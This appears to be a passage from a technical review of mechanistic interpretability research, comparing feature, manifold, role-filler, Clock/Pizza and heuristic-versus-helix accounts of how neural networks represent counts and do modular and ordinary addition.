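Gurnee and colleagues described the character count both as a set of features and as a curve. The features came from a crosscoder, which is similar to an SAE but covers several layers at once. Ten of its ten million features tracked the count. For example, one was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Features for higher counts had wider ranges. The curve came from averaging the activations for each count from 1 to 150.

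| | Features | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 10 features | One curve in a six-dimensional subspace |
| What gives the count | Which two or three features are active, and how strongly | The position along the curve |
| Fit to the 150 averages | Close, with slight kinks near each feature's direction | Six dimensions hold 95% of the variance |
| Comparison with line width | Many links between pairs of features | A rotation in each boundary head |
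| What researchers need beforehand | Nothing specific to line breaks | The number of characters at each token |

The model stores the count along a curve through six dimensions, which keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable and all the vectors at similar lengths. On a straight line, 150 evenly spaced points would need either very small gaps or very long vectors at one end. A simple probe would have suggested a third description, that the count lies along a straight line, because a single direction predicts it with an $R^2$ of 0.985.

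To test causality, the researchers subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count. Making this change within the six-dimensional subspace, at two tokens and in three early layers, was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Ablating the subspace greatly worsened predictions only where the next token was a line break. This is good evidence that the model uses the subspace, but we can't use these results to decide whether features or a curve describe it better, because the ten features reconstruct nearly the same curve.

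Gurnee and colleagues prefer the curve because it is simpler. They consider the feature account true and call finding any true, understandable description an achievement, but they think the feature account imposes a "complexity tax" by splitting one operation into many small interactions. From the features alone, a reader would see count features and width features activating boundary features in many combinations, and could easily miss that one rotation explains them all. But the curve took a lot of researchers' time, and they could draw it only because they could count the characters.

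### Why one curve allows many dictionaries

Curves may also explain some of the disagreement between SAEs trained on the same model. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, treat an activation as a sum of points from different manifolds, only a few of which are present at once. In the simplest case, a small, fixed group of features spans the whole manifold. For a circle, two perpendicular directions $u$ and $v$ are enough, but any rotated pair works equally well:

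$$\cos\theta\,u + \sin\theta\,v = \cos(\theta - \varphi)\,u' + \sin(\theta - \varphi)\,v'$$

Here $\theta$ is the position on the circle, and $u'$ and $v'$ are the original directions rotated by the angle $\varphi$. (Feature strengths can't be negative, but an offset can shift the circle so that they don't need to be.) An SAE can also tile the manifold with many features that each cover a small region, and there are many ways to place the tiles. If every point on a circle were equally common, shifting all the tiles by the same amount would not change the training loss, so the random seed could determine their positions.

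Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and examined concepts such as temperature, age, colour and dates. In practice, the SAEs used many more features per manifold than it had dimensions, and the features overlapped. Some features were active for years with a particular last digit, and others carried information about the decade. A label for any one of these features would give little idea of the curve. Strengthening a single feature can also push the activation off the curve, which may be why steering models with individual features often works poorly.

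The number of active features also matters. In artificial data made from 48 known manifolds, with four present at a time, small groups of features captured the manifolds best when the SAE could use about four features per example. With fewer features, unrelated manifolds had to share them, and with many more, each manifold had redundant features.

Bhalla and colleagues found little agreement between the Llama SAEs when they compared feature directions, but close agreement when they compared how the features responded to points on a particular manifold. They conclude that SAEs preserve the geometry even when individual features differ. That fits Gerasimov and colleagues' suggestion that SAEs with different seeds divide the same subspace in different ways. Some of this agreement is expected, because any SAE that reconstructs the activations well must preserve their arrangement, as Bhalla and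 colleagues note. The SAEs also differed in type and size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the seed.

The line-length study seems to conflict with this, because crosscoders of three different sizes divided the character count into very similar ranges. Gurnee and colleagues call this division "in some sense *canonical*" and suggest that the start of the line anchors it. A circle has no starting point, so both results could be right. Even for line lengths, some features split. Three were active over much the same range of counts, but one responded to lines of any width, another mainly to long lines, and the third mainly near the end of a line.

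The type of SAE can also affect which manifolds researchers find. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that every type builds in assumptions about how a model arranges its concepts, so switching types can reveal some concepts and hide others.

### Roles and fillers

A list of features can also hide how the parts of a sentence fit together. If a model represented a sentence by adding up one vector per word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* proposes that models first combine each word with its position. A filler is an element of a structure, such as "cats", and a role is the position it occupies, such as subject. Each has its own vector, and the representation of the whole structure is

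$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

The product $f \otimes r$ is a matrix that contains every entry of the filler vector multiplied by every entry of the role vector, and $W$ and $b$ turn the summed matrix into an activation vector. Suppose that "cats" is $(2, 1)$, "dogs" is $(1, 3)$, the subject role is $(1, 0)$ and the object role is $(0, 1)$. Leaving out the verb, the sums for the two sentences are

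$$\text{cats chase dogs: } \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{dogs chase cats: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Swapping the nouns swaps the columns. If we added only the fillers, both sentences would give $(3, 4)$.

An ordinary dictionary could represent the same information with one feature for each pair, such as "cats as subject", but it would need many more features. One of the paper's experiments used lists with 300 possible nouns and 12 possible positions, which would require 3,600 pair features, compared with 312 filler and role vectors.

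The researchers fitted these vectors to a model's activations and replaced the activations with the resulting approximation. For simple sentences in seven language models, they had trained a decoder to reconstruct each sentence from the activation at its full stop, and it was still right every time when given the approximation. Because the decoder was not part of the models, the researchers also replaced the input representations in one model, GPT-OSS, and had it continue with tasks such as arithmetic and rewriting sentences.

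Two further results suggest that the models combine roles and fillers systematically. The researchers edited the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" by moving "clever" from the subject's adjective to the object's, and the network then behaved as if the sentence had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". They also fitted the vectors to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and the approximation still worked on sentences in which it was. There would be no reason to expect this if each role-filler pair had its own feature.

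However, researchers have to choose the roles in advance, and a good fit doesn't prove they chose the right ones. In simple sentences, the subject is always in the same place, so grammatical roles and word positions are interchangeable. When sentence structure varied more, positions counted from both ends fitted the full-stop activations much better than grammatical roles did. Someone who had tested only simple sentences could have wrongly concluded that these activations are organised by grammar.

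### The case for single features

Roles and curves are easier to test than to discover. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to explain line breaking with probes and patching, and made little progress because they had not separated the character count from the line width, did not expect the model to represent the width only at line breaks, and began with probes for a single direction. They found the right quantities through the features of a crosscoder, although nobody had trained it with line lengths in mind. Even so, dozens of features looked vaguely related to line breaks until the researchers tested them on text with known line widths.

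Engels and colleagues also found their circles through SAE features, but this works only if researchers can tell which features belong together. Bhalla and colleagues argue that grouping features by direction can fail, because features that span a manifold may be perpendicular, and those that tile distant parts of it may have little in common. They instead looked at which features tend to be active together and which tend to exclude each other. In a small test with three features each for colours, weekdays and temperature, this separated the concepts much more clearly than direction did. The method also found a manifold they had not been looking for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. They still consider the method unreliable because many features respond to a mixture of concepts, and they describe it as a workaround until there are better alternatives to SAEs.

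Researchers sometimes have no obvious curve to look for. Gurnee and colleagues could order character counts from 1 to 150, but they had no comparable scale for the step in which the model selects "aluminum" as the next word, so they described that step with features alone.

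## Modular addition in small networks: two algorithms or one?

Circles like the one for weekdays also appear in very small networks trained only on modular addition, which works like a clock face. Five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock, so 10 + 5 = 3 modulo 12. In general, the answer is the remainder after dividing $a + b$ by a fixed number $p$, the modulus. If $p$ is 113, there are only 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can run a network on all of them and compare every output with a formula. Even so, they disagree about whether these networks learn one algorithm or several, largely because they use different units of analysis.

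### The Clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, trained on addition modulo 113. The network represents each number as an angle, by placing $a$ at the point

$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = 2\pi k/p$$

The whole number $k$ is the frequency. Counting from 0 to $p$ goes around the circle $k$ times. The attention and MLP layers then add the two angles, using identities such as

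$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$

and the network gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) called this method the Clock. Other researchers have since looked for it in large language models.

A single frequency barely separates the right answer from wrong ones. With $k = 1$, an answer that is too high by one still scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies, and a wrong answer that scores high at one of them usually scores low at others.

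A weighted sum of five such cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Ablating any of the five frequencies made its predictions much worse, while ablating all the others reduced the loss by 70%. Most neurons also specialised in a single frequency, which explained more than 85% of the variance in activations for 433 of the 512.

### The Pizza

The Clock has to multiply a quantity that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$. Attention can do this, because it multiplies vectors by weights that themselves depend on the input. Zhong and colleagues trained transformers with a modulus of 59 and held the attention weights constant in some of them, so that attention could only add the two vectors. These networks still placed the numbers on circles and still learned the task, but they averaged the two points:

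$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

The average lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on $a + b$. The points for each answer therefore fall into two opposite slices, like slices of a pizza. The MLP converts the position into the score

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \big|\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\big|\,\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

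The sums 19 + 20 and 5 + 34 both equal 39. At a frequency of 1, the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases, while the Pizza gives it 0.999 for 19 + 20 but only 0.027 for 5 + 34. This is because 5 and 34 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their average is close to the centre, where all the slices meet.

Zhong and colleagues based a measure called distance irrelevance on this difference. It is the variation in the right answer's score among pairs with the same $a - b$, divided by the variation over all pairs. A low value means the score depends on the distance between the two numbers, as in the Pizza algorithm. Their other measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how the scores respond to small changes in each of the two input vectors. If a network uses only the average of the two vectors, the responses are identical. The table shows the results for their two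 main examples.

| | Constant attention | Trained attention |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Accuracy with only three circles left in the embeddings | 91.4% | 100% |

They also removed all but one circle from the embeddings. The accuracy of the network with constant attention then fell to zero at particular values of $a - b$, while the other network's accuracy did not depend on $a - b$. With one circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

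Increasing the strength of attention switched the trained networks from mostly Pizza to mostly Clock, and the switch occurred at a higher strength in wider networks. But these comparisons cover only networks with clearly circular embeddings, which made up 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task.

### Inside the MLP

Zhong and colleagues established what the MLP computes by running it on every input, which doesn't explain how it does so. The average of the two points contains the angle $w(a+b)/2$, and the output needs twice that angle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out how the MLP doubles it in networks with constant attention. Each neuron responds most strongly at a particular angle, set by its input phase $\phi$, and the phase of its output weights is almost exactly $2\phi$. Leaving aside the factor for distance, the sum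 over all the neurons with one frequency approximates the integral

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\big[\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2} + \phi\big)\big]\cos(wc + 2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Each neuron contributes one rectangle to a sum that approximates an integral, the area under a curve. A single neuron gives a poor estimate of the answer, so the natural unit of analysis is the whole group of neurons that share a frequency. In the main network, the group's sum differed from the integral by 3 to 5% on average. Yip and colleagues could also bound the error from the weights, without running the MLP on every pair of inputs, but these bounds were much looser, at 48 to 70%. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar account of simpler two-layer networks, in which the errors of individual neurons cancel as in a majority vote.

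Yip and colleagues also found that the Clock formula fit the complete logits of their supposed Pizza network better than the Pizza formula did, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 compared with 0.86. They then split ReLU into two parts, half its input and half the absolute value of its input. The Pizza formula was the better fit for the part of the logits that comes from the absolute value, with an $R^2$ of 0.99 compared with 0.85.

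The explanation is that most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency. This adds a term proportional to

$$-\cos(w(a-b))\,\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

For 5 + 34, $\cos(w(a-b))$ is close to −1, so the extra term raises the right answer's score where the Pizza is weakest. Zhong and colleagues had seen circles with this effect but concluded that they did not contribute significantly to the final predictions, because these circles alone gave only 16.7% accuracy. The two findings are compatible, since a term can change the scores without often changing which answer ranks first. But a network can then look like a Pizza when researchers isolate one circle and like a Clock when they fit its complete output.

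### Approximate cosets

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They group neurons by frequency and compare the groups to steps in the Chinese remainder theorem. According to this theorem, you can identify any whole number from 0 to 90 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the first remainder is 3, the number could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If the second is 10, it could be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. Mathematicians call each list a coset.

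The number 59 is prime, so it can't be split up like this. But a neuron with frequency 15 goes through a full cycle every 59/15 = 3.93 numbers, so if it fires strongly at $a$, it also fires strongly near $a \pm 4$. McCracken and colleagues take this example from Zhong's own network with constant attention. A step of 4 is one full cycle plus about 6 degrees, so the cosine declines slowly, from 1 at its peak to 0.994 after one step and 0.977 after two. They define an approximate coset as the numbers within a certain number of steps of a centre $c$:

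$$\{c - k_1 d,\ \dots,\ c - d,\ c,\ c + d,\ \dots,\ c + k_2 d\}$$

When the frequency $f$ and the modulus share no factor greater than 1, the step size $d$ is the number for which $f \times d$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by the modulus. Here 15 × 4 = 60, which is 1 modulo 59.

Each group of neurons gives higher scores to an approximate coset that contains the right answer, and adding up the groups gives the right answer the highest total. The same network also uses frequencies 3 and 17. If every frequency contributes a cosine, as in the Clock formula, the right answer scores 3. The answer that is 4 too high gets 0.99 from frequency 15, but only 0.57 from frequency 17 and 0.29 from frequency 3, for a total of 1.86. Adding up the groups works whether the network multiplies its inputs or averages them.

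### Testing the claim of one algorithm

McCracken and colleagues prove that first-layer neurons fire only on approximate cosets if their inputs are simple waves in $a$ and $b$. This is weaker support than it sounds because, as they acknowledge, their powerful definition makes the proof simple. For example, with frequency 15 and modulus 59, the cosine stays positive for 14 steps on either side of its peak, so the approximate coset contains 29 of the 59 numbers. Approximate cosets also overlap and have no natural boundary, unlike true cosets, which divide the numbers into separate lists.

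Testing the assumption that neurons are simple waves provides better evidence, because the assumption could have been false. McCracken and colleagues trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers under many training settings, then replaced the neurons with fitted waves. Accuracy usually stayed at 100%, but in the deeper layers of transformers the fit also needed waves in $a + b$, like those in the Clock.

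Theoretical work gives some reason to expect single-frequency neurons, but they are not inevitable. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that one frequency survives in each neuron of a 1,024-neuron network trained on addition modulo 15. But Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, shows that a neuron trained on its own does not always settle on a single frequency.

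McCracken and colleagues also prove that if the shared algorithm uses random frequencies, a number proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to separate the right answer clearly from the others. For a modulus of 89, one choice of constants gives about 4.5 frequencies. The theorem doesn't predict how many frequencies a network will learn, but the number in trained networks did grow roughly logarithmically, up to a modulus of 4,999 for MLPs. This applies only to networks that learn their own input vectors or have more than one hidden layer. Other networks learn every possible frequency, as He and colleagues found with all 11 frequencies for a modulus of 23. McCracken and colleagues don't know what causes the difference.

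Another test is whether networks prefer exact cosets when the modulus has factors. They did with a modulus of 66, but with 91 (7 × 13), MLPs used all frequencies about equally often across 100,000 random seeds, as they did with the prime 89. McCracken and colleagues treat the preference at 66 as strong evidence that networks try to follow the remainder theorem, and the lack of one at 91 as strong evidence that they learn the same thing for prime and composite numbers. This test can't count against the claim if both results support it.

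Several of the same researchers later went beyond the claim that both networks fit a general template, arguing that the supposed Clock network starts out like a Pizza. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) took all the neurons with one frequency and plotted their inputs, before ReLU, for every pair of numbers. The points would form a circle if attention had already added the angles, as Zhong and colleagues describe for the Clock, and fill a disc if it had only averaged the vectors. Both of Zhong and colleagues' main examples produced a disc, and two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

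This is good evidence against Zhong's account of what attention does in the Clock, but the disc describes only one stage of the computation. Nanda and colleagues fitted neuron activations after ReLU, which can itself produce waves in $a + b$ from separate waves in $a$ and $b$. In networks with trained attention, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found a few neurons whose inputs already contained waves in $a + b$, so attention does seem to do some of the multiplication.

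Their own comparisons show that networks with constant attention and networks with trained attention are not identical. They trained hundreds of networks and compared the statistical distance between these two types with the distance between an MLP that adds its two input vectors and one that receives them side by side. The distance between the attention networks was only about a tenth of the distance between the MLPs when measured by which inputs activated neurons most strongly, but more than half when measured by gradient symmetricity. The attention networks are therefore much more alike in how their neurons respond than in how their outputs depend on the inputs.

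Treating the two as one algorithm ignores the factor that depends on $a - b$. There is then no reason to expect Zhong and colleagues' finding that, with only one circle left, one network failed at particular distances between $a$ and $b$ while the other did not. Predicting how a damaged network will fail requires this distinction, but estimating how many frequencies a network will use may not.

An accurate network would count against the shared algorithm if its neurons did not fit a few simple waves, or if it learned its own input vectors but needed a number of frequencies proportional to the modulus. McCracken and colleagues deliberately leave open how the network combines the two angles, so a new way of combining them would not count against the algorithm, and evidence for the algorithm can't show that the Clock and the Pizza combine them in the same way.

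## Addition in language models: many heuristics or one algorithm?

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text along with everything else, unlike networks trained only on modular addition. Two studies of how language models add reached opposite conclusions, although both analysed GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined neurons and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a collection of simple rules with no overall procedure. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examined subspaces and concluded that the models run a version of the Clock algorithm, which adds numbers as angles.

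### Rules for 226 − 68

Nikankin and colleagues mostly describe Llama 3 8B, which treats each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token. The prompt "226 − 68 =" therefore has four tokens, and the model has to predict 158 at the last one. To find the components that matter, they replaced the activation of one MLP or one attention head with its value from another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If $r$ is the right answer, 158, and $r'$ is the other prompt's answer, 38, the effect of the replacement is

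$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right) - 1$$

where $P$ and $P^*$ are the probabilities before and after it. The effect is large if the replacement makes 38 more likely or 158 less likely.

A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and the MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer there. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20. When Nikankin and colleagues set the other heads to their average values, the circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96. Faithfulness is based on the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit of any token, so a high score doesn't guarantee a right answer. A model that gives the right answer a logit of 24 and a wrong one 25 gets a ratio of 0.96. The circuit also contained every MLP, so the experiment doesn't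 test individual neurons.

They then patched neurons one at a time. In each of the later layers, about 200 neurons (1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness. They chose these neurons separately for each operation, because roughly 45% of the important neurons for any one operation were unique to it.

To see what a neuron responds to, the researchers recorded its activation for every pair of numbers. One neuron in layer 24 was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and its output weights raised the scores of those numbers. From such patterns, the researchers defined several types of rules by hand. Most are based on a range, a remainder (such as the first number being even), or a digit pattern (such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place). A few apply when the two numbers are equal, or when the result of a division belongs to a small set.

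A program then matched neurons to rules. If a rule covered $k$ prompts, the program took the $k$ prompts on which the neuron was most active and counted how many satisfied the rule. For rules about the result, it ranked prompts by how much the neuron raised the right answer's score. An overlap of 60% counted as a match, and 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation matched at least one rule. Some neurons could match by chance because there are so many possible ranges, remainders and digit patterns, so the ablation experiments are better evidence.

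When Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons for one rule to zero, accuracy on prompts to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%. It fell less on other prompts. In Pythia-6.9B, they also ablated 25 neurons per layer associated with the rules that applied to a particular prompt. This reduced accuracy to almost zero at every stage of training they examined, while ablating randomly chosen important neurons reduced it much less. They conclude that each rule raises the right answer's score a little, and that the model succeeds because many rules apply at once.

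### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark began with how the models represent a number. They used the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, of which GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. They approximated the residual stream at the token for a number $a$ as

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^{\top}, \qquad B(a) = \Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\Big]$$

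with periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix $C$ gives each of the nine entries its own direction in activation space. As $a$ grows, the first entry moves along a straight line while each cosine and sine pair goes round a circle. With a single period, the result would be a helix, the shape of a coiled spring.

They tested the helix with activation patching. They ran the model on a sum with a different first number, then replaced the activation at that number's token with the helix's approximation of the activation for $a$. The table shows how much this raised the logit of the correct answer to $a + b$ in GPT-J, at the best layer.

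| What they inserted | Rise in the logit |
|---|---|
| The real activation | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the straight line | 6.83 |
| Nine principal components of the real activation | 6.13 |
| Polynomial in $a$ | 3.09 |

A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers also worked on the other 20%, but a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect. These results are strong evidence that the model uses something like a helix when it adds. The helix did worse than the principal components on three of five other tasks, including integer division, so it doesn't capture everything the model represents about numbers.

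GPT-J then appears to add in three stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token. MLPs 14 to 18 turn these into a helix for $a + b$, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn that into scores for the possible answers. When Kantamneni and Tegmark kept about 1% of the neurons and set the rest to their averages, GPT-J still answered 80% of the prompts correctly. They modelled the input to each neuron they kept as a mixture of straight lines and waves in $a$, $b$ and $a + b$. Replacing the real inputs with the modelled ones preserved roughly 75% of the performance. Each neuron's model has 27 adjustable numbers, so it is fairly flexible, but it has to fit thousands of sums.

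The addition step itself is the least certain part. The Clock needs some component to multiply a wave in $a$ by a wave in $b$. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs do this, but they could not isolate the step. They show the MLPs' inputs and outputs, but the Pizza algorithm also starts with circles for two numbers and ends with waves in their sum, so the evidence supports computing with waves more strongly than it supports the Clock in particular. The helix for $a + b$ also fitted Llama less well than the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm, partly because Nikankin and colleagues found neurons in Llama 3 8B unlike any the pair had seen in GPT-J.

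### One neuron, two descriptions

Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the weighted sum that goes into a neuron's nonlinear function, while Nikankin and colleagues recorded the function's output.

Suppose that a neuron's weighted sum is a wave with period 5 that peaks when $s = a + b$ is 4, 9, 14 and so on, lowered by 0.5:

$$x(s) = \cos\tfrac{2\pi(s-4)}{5} - 0.5$$

| Remainder when the sum is divided by 5 | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
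|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 or 0 | −0.19 | 0 |
| 2 or 1 | −1.31 | 0 |

The neuron samples a wave before ReLU and follows the rule "the result is 4 modulo 5" after it, and both descriptions are exact.

The matching program would assign the same rule even if the neuron had no ReLU, because the rule covers the fifth of possible sums where the wave is highest and the program ignores the rest of the wave. It would also tend to label a slow wave as a range, because a wave with period 100 hardly changes between 14 and 15 and stays high for many numbers in a row.

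Rules and waves are still different claims. A neuron that is 1 when the rule applies and 0 otherwise can be written as

$$\tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{2}{5}\cos\tfrac{2\pi(s-4)}{5} + \tfrac{2}{5}\cos\tfrac{4\pi(s-4)}{5}$$

A single wave with period 5 explains only half of the variance in this neuron's activations, so researchers could tell the two apart by looking at the weaker activations as well as the strongest.

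For the sum 6 + 8, one neuron might favour even results and another results that are 4 modulo 5. Together they favour numbers ending in 4, and a neuron that responds to a range of results, or whose response varies slowly with the result, can then favour 14 over 4 and 24. These neurons could be following separate rules or carrying out parts of one algorithm. If there is one algorithm, the neurons with a given period should be coordinated so that their combined output represents the correct angle for every sum, whereas separate rules could fail for some sums.

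### Digits and lookup tables

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, grouped neurons by digit position. They gave Llama 3 8B and other models three-digit additions without carrying. For each position, they selected the neurons whose activations best distinguished the single-digit sums there, such as 7 + 1 in the units place of 347 + 231.

They tested each group by copying its activations from another sum. For example, 347 + 231 = 578 and 261 + 512 = 773. If the units group controls only the last digit, copying its activations from the second sum into the first should give 573. In Llama 3 8B, the predicted answer appeared in 51% of tests for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, the rates were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. All these figures use the selection threshold that worked best for each group.

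The groups were also large, together containing on average about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer of Llama 3 8B, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. Baeumel and colleagues selected neurons for the information they carry, whether or not each one affects the answer much.

A model that adds with waves could behave much the same way. Neurons with periods of 2, 5 and 10 depend only on the last digits of the two numbers, so they would end up in the units group. The two accounts predict different results for some swaps. If the original answer is 578 and the new last digit is 1, separate digit circuits should give 571, while waves should favour 581, which is closer to 578. In the units test on Llama 3 8B, the probability of the original answer fell by 79 percentage points, but the total probability of all the possible combinations of digits from the two answers rose by only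 49. The other 30 points went to different numbers, and it would be useful to know how many were near misses like 581.

Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, used layers as the unit and found that probes could read both carries and sums almost perfectly by layer 19 of the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. Probes for the separate digits of the answer did well only after about layer 28. However, each sum probe had to distinguish just ten neighbouring results, such as 500 to 509, which differ only in the last digit, so these findings are weaker evidence than they seem that the model works out the sum before its digits.

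*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku using transcoder features as the unit. Baeumel and colleagues summarise the result as two pathways, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that works out its last digit. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, gives the example of 36 + 59. One feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5, like an entry in a lookup table. Another feature represents a sum of about 92. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

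The lookup feature resembles one of Nikankin and colleagues' rules, except that it responds to a pair of digits and not just to the result. It also fits the digit-by-digit account of how the model computes the units digit, but the rough estimate does not work digit by digit. In the wave account, the estimate corresponds to long periods and the last digit to short ones.

### Do the neurons stay the same in words and code?

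If a model had separate rules for each way of writing a problem, it might use different neurons for "23 + 45 =", a word problem and a line of Python. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this in three Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters. They found the most important neurons for each format separately, then took the ones all three formats shared.

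The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, so the formats differ more in their less important neurons. For addition and subtraction, keeping only the shared neurons in the later MLPs almost restored full performance once the sets had about 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Ablating only the shared neurons quickly reduced performance, while ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect. The researchers left the attention heads and the earlier layers intact, so the model could still extract numbers differently from a story than from a program.

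They also looked at problems that a model solved in one format but not in another. When they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one, the model answered correctly in more than 97% of cases for addition and subtraction. They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. The result shows that later computation can use these activations in either format. It is weaker evidence about why the model failed, because both runs used the same two numbers, so the copied activations may simply have contained the answer.

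The rules were less stable than the neurons. For addition in Llama 3 8B, only 53.9% of the shared neurons received exactly the same set of labels in all three formats, and for the other operations only 20% to 25% did. Many of the remaining neurons kept some of their labels. But each label covered a broad family of rules, such as "remainder of the result", so a neuron that switched from responding to even results to responding to multiples of three would count as unchanged.

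If a neuron follows a wave, small changes in its strongest activations could change its label without changing its function much. The instability is therefore a reason to doubt the labels, but not to doubt that the models reuse the neurons.

### Twenty-eight neurons for sums and months

Feucht and colleagues also traced calendar arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B to individual neurons. They found that when asked "What month is six months after August?", the model adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and then converts 14 to February, rather than rotating six steps around its circle of months.

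The sum appears at the last token in layer 18. Just before that layer's MLP, the researchers could use distributed alignment search (DAS) to change the starting month or the number of months separately, with accuracies of 93% and 98%. Just after the MLP, the accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, but they could now change the answer. They saw a similar pattern for weekdays, hours and plain addition.

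They found the circle throughout the network at the month's own token, but at the last token they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. They searched only the five main dimensions of the activations, so they could have missed a fainter circle, but swaps between tasks support the same conclusion. When they copied the relevant subspace from a month question into a plain addition problem, the model gave the predicted number in more than 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct, and it never answered with a month. Copying from questions whose sums were 9 and 21 produced different numbers, although both sums mean September and would be the same point on a circle of months.

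These results are compatible with Engels and colleagues' finding that moving a point around the circle changes the model's answer, because the circle can represent the month named in the question even if the model doesn't add by rotating around it.

To find the neurons responsible, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's output direction lay inside the subspace that DAS had found for the answer. For addition, 28 neurons in layer 18 exceeded a threshold that the researchers chose by eye for that task. Sixteen neurons exceeded the same threshold for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28. The table shows the model's accuracy when the researchers set some of the neurons in layer 18 to zero. The calendar questions cover one cycle, such as 1 to 12 months ahead.

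| Task | Unchanged model | Only the 28 neurons kept | The 28 neurons set to zero | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons make up about 0.2% of that layer's MLP and account for most of its effect on these tasks. Other components must also contribute to addition, because all the other layers continued to run and accuracy stayed well above chance without the 28 neurons. When only these neurons were kept in the layer, most errors were on sums of two large numbers, and Feucht and colleagues suspect that they missed some neurons with long periods.

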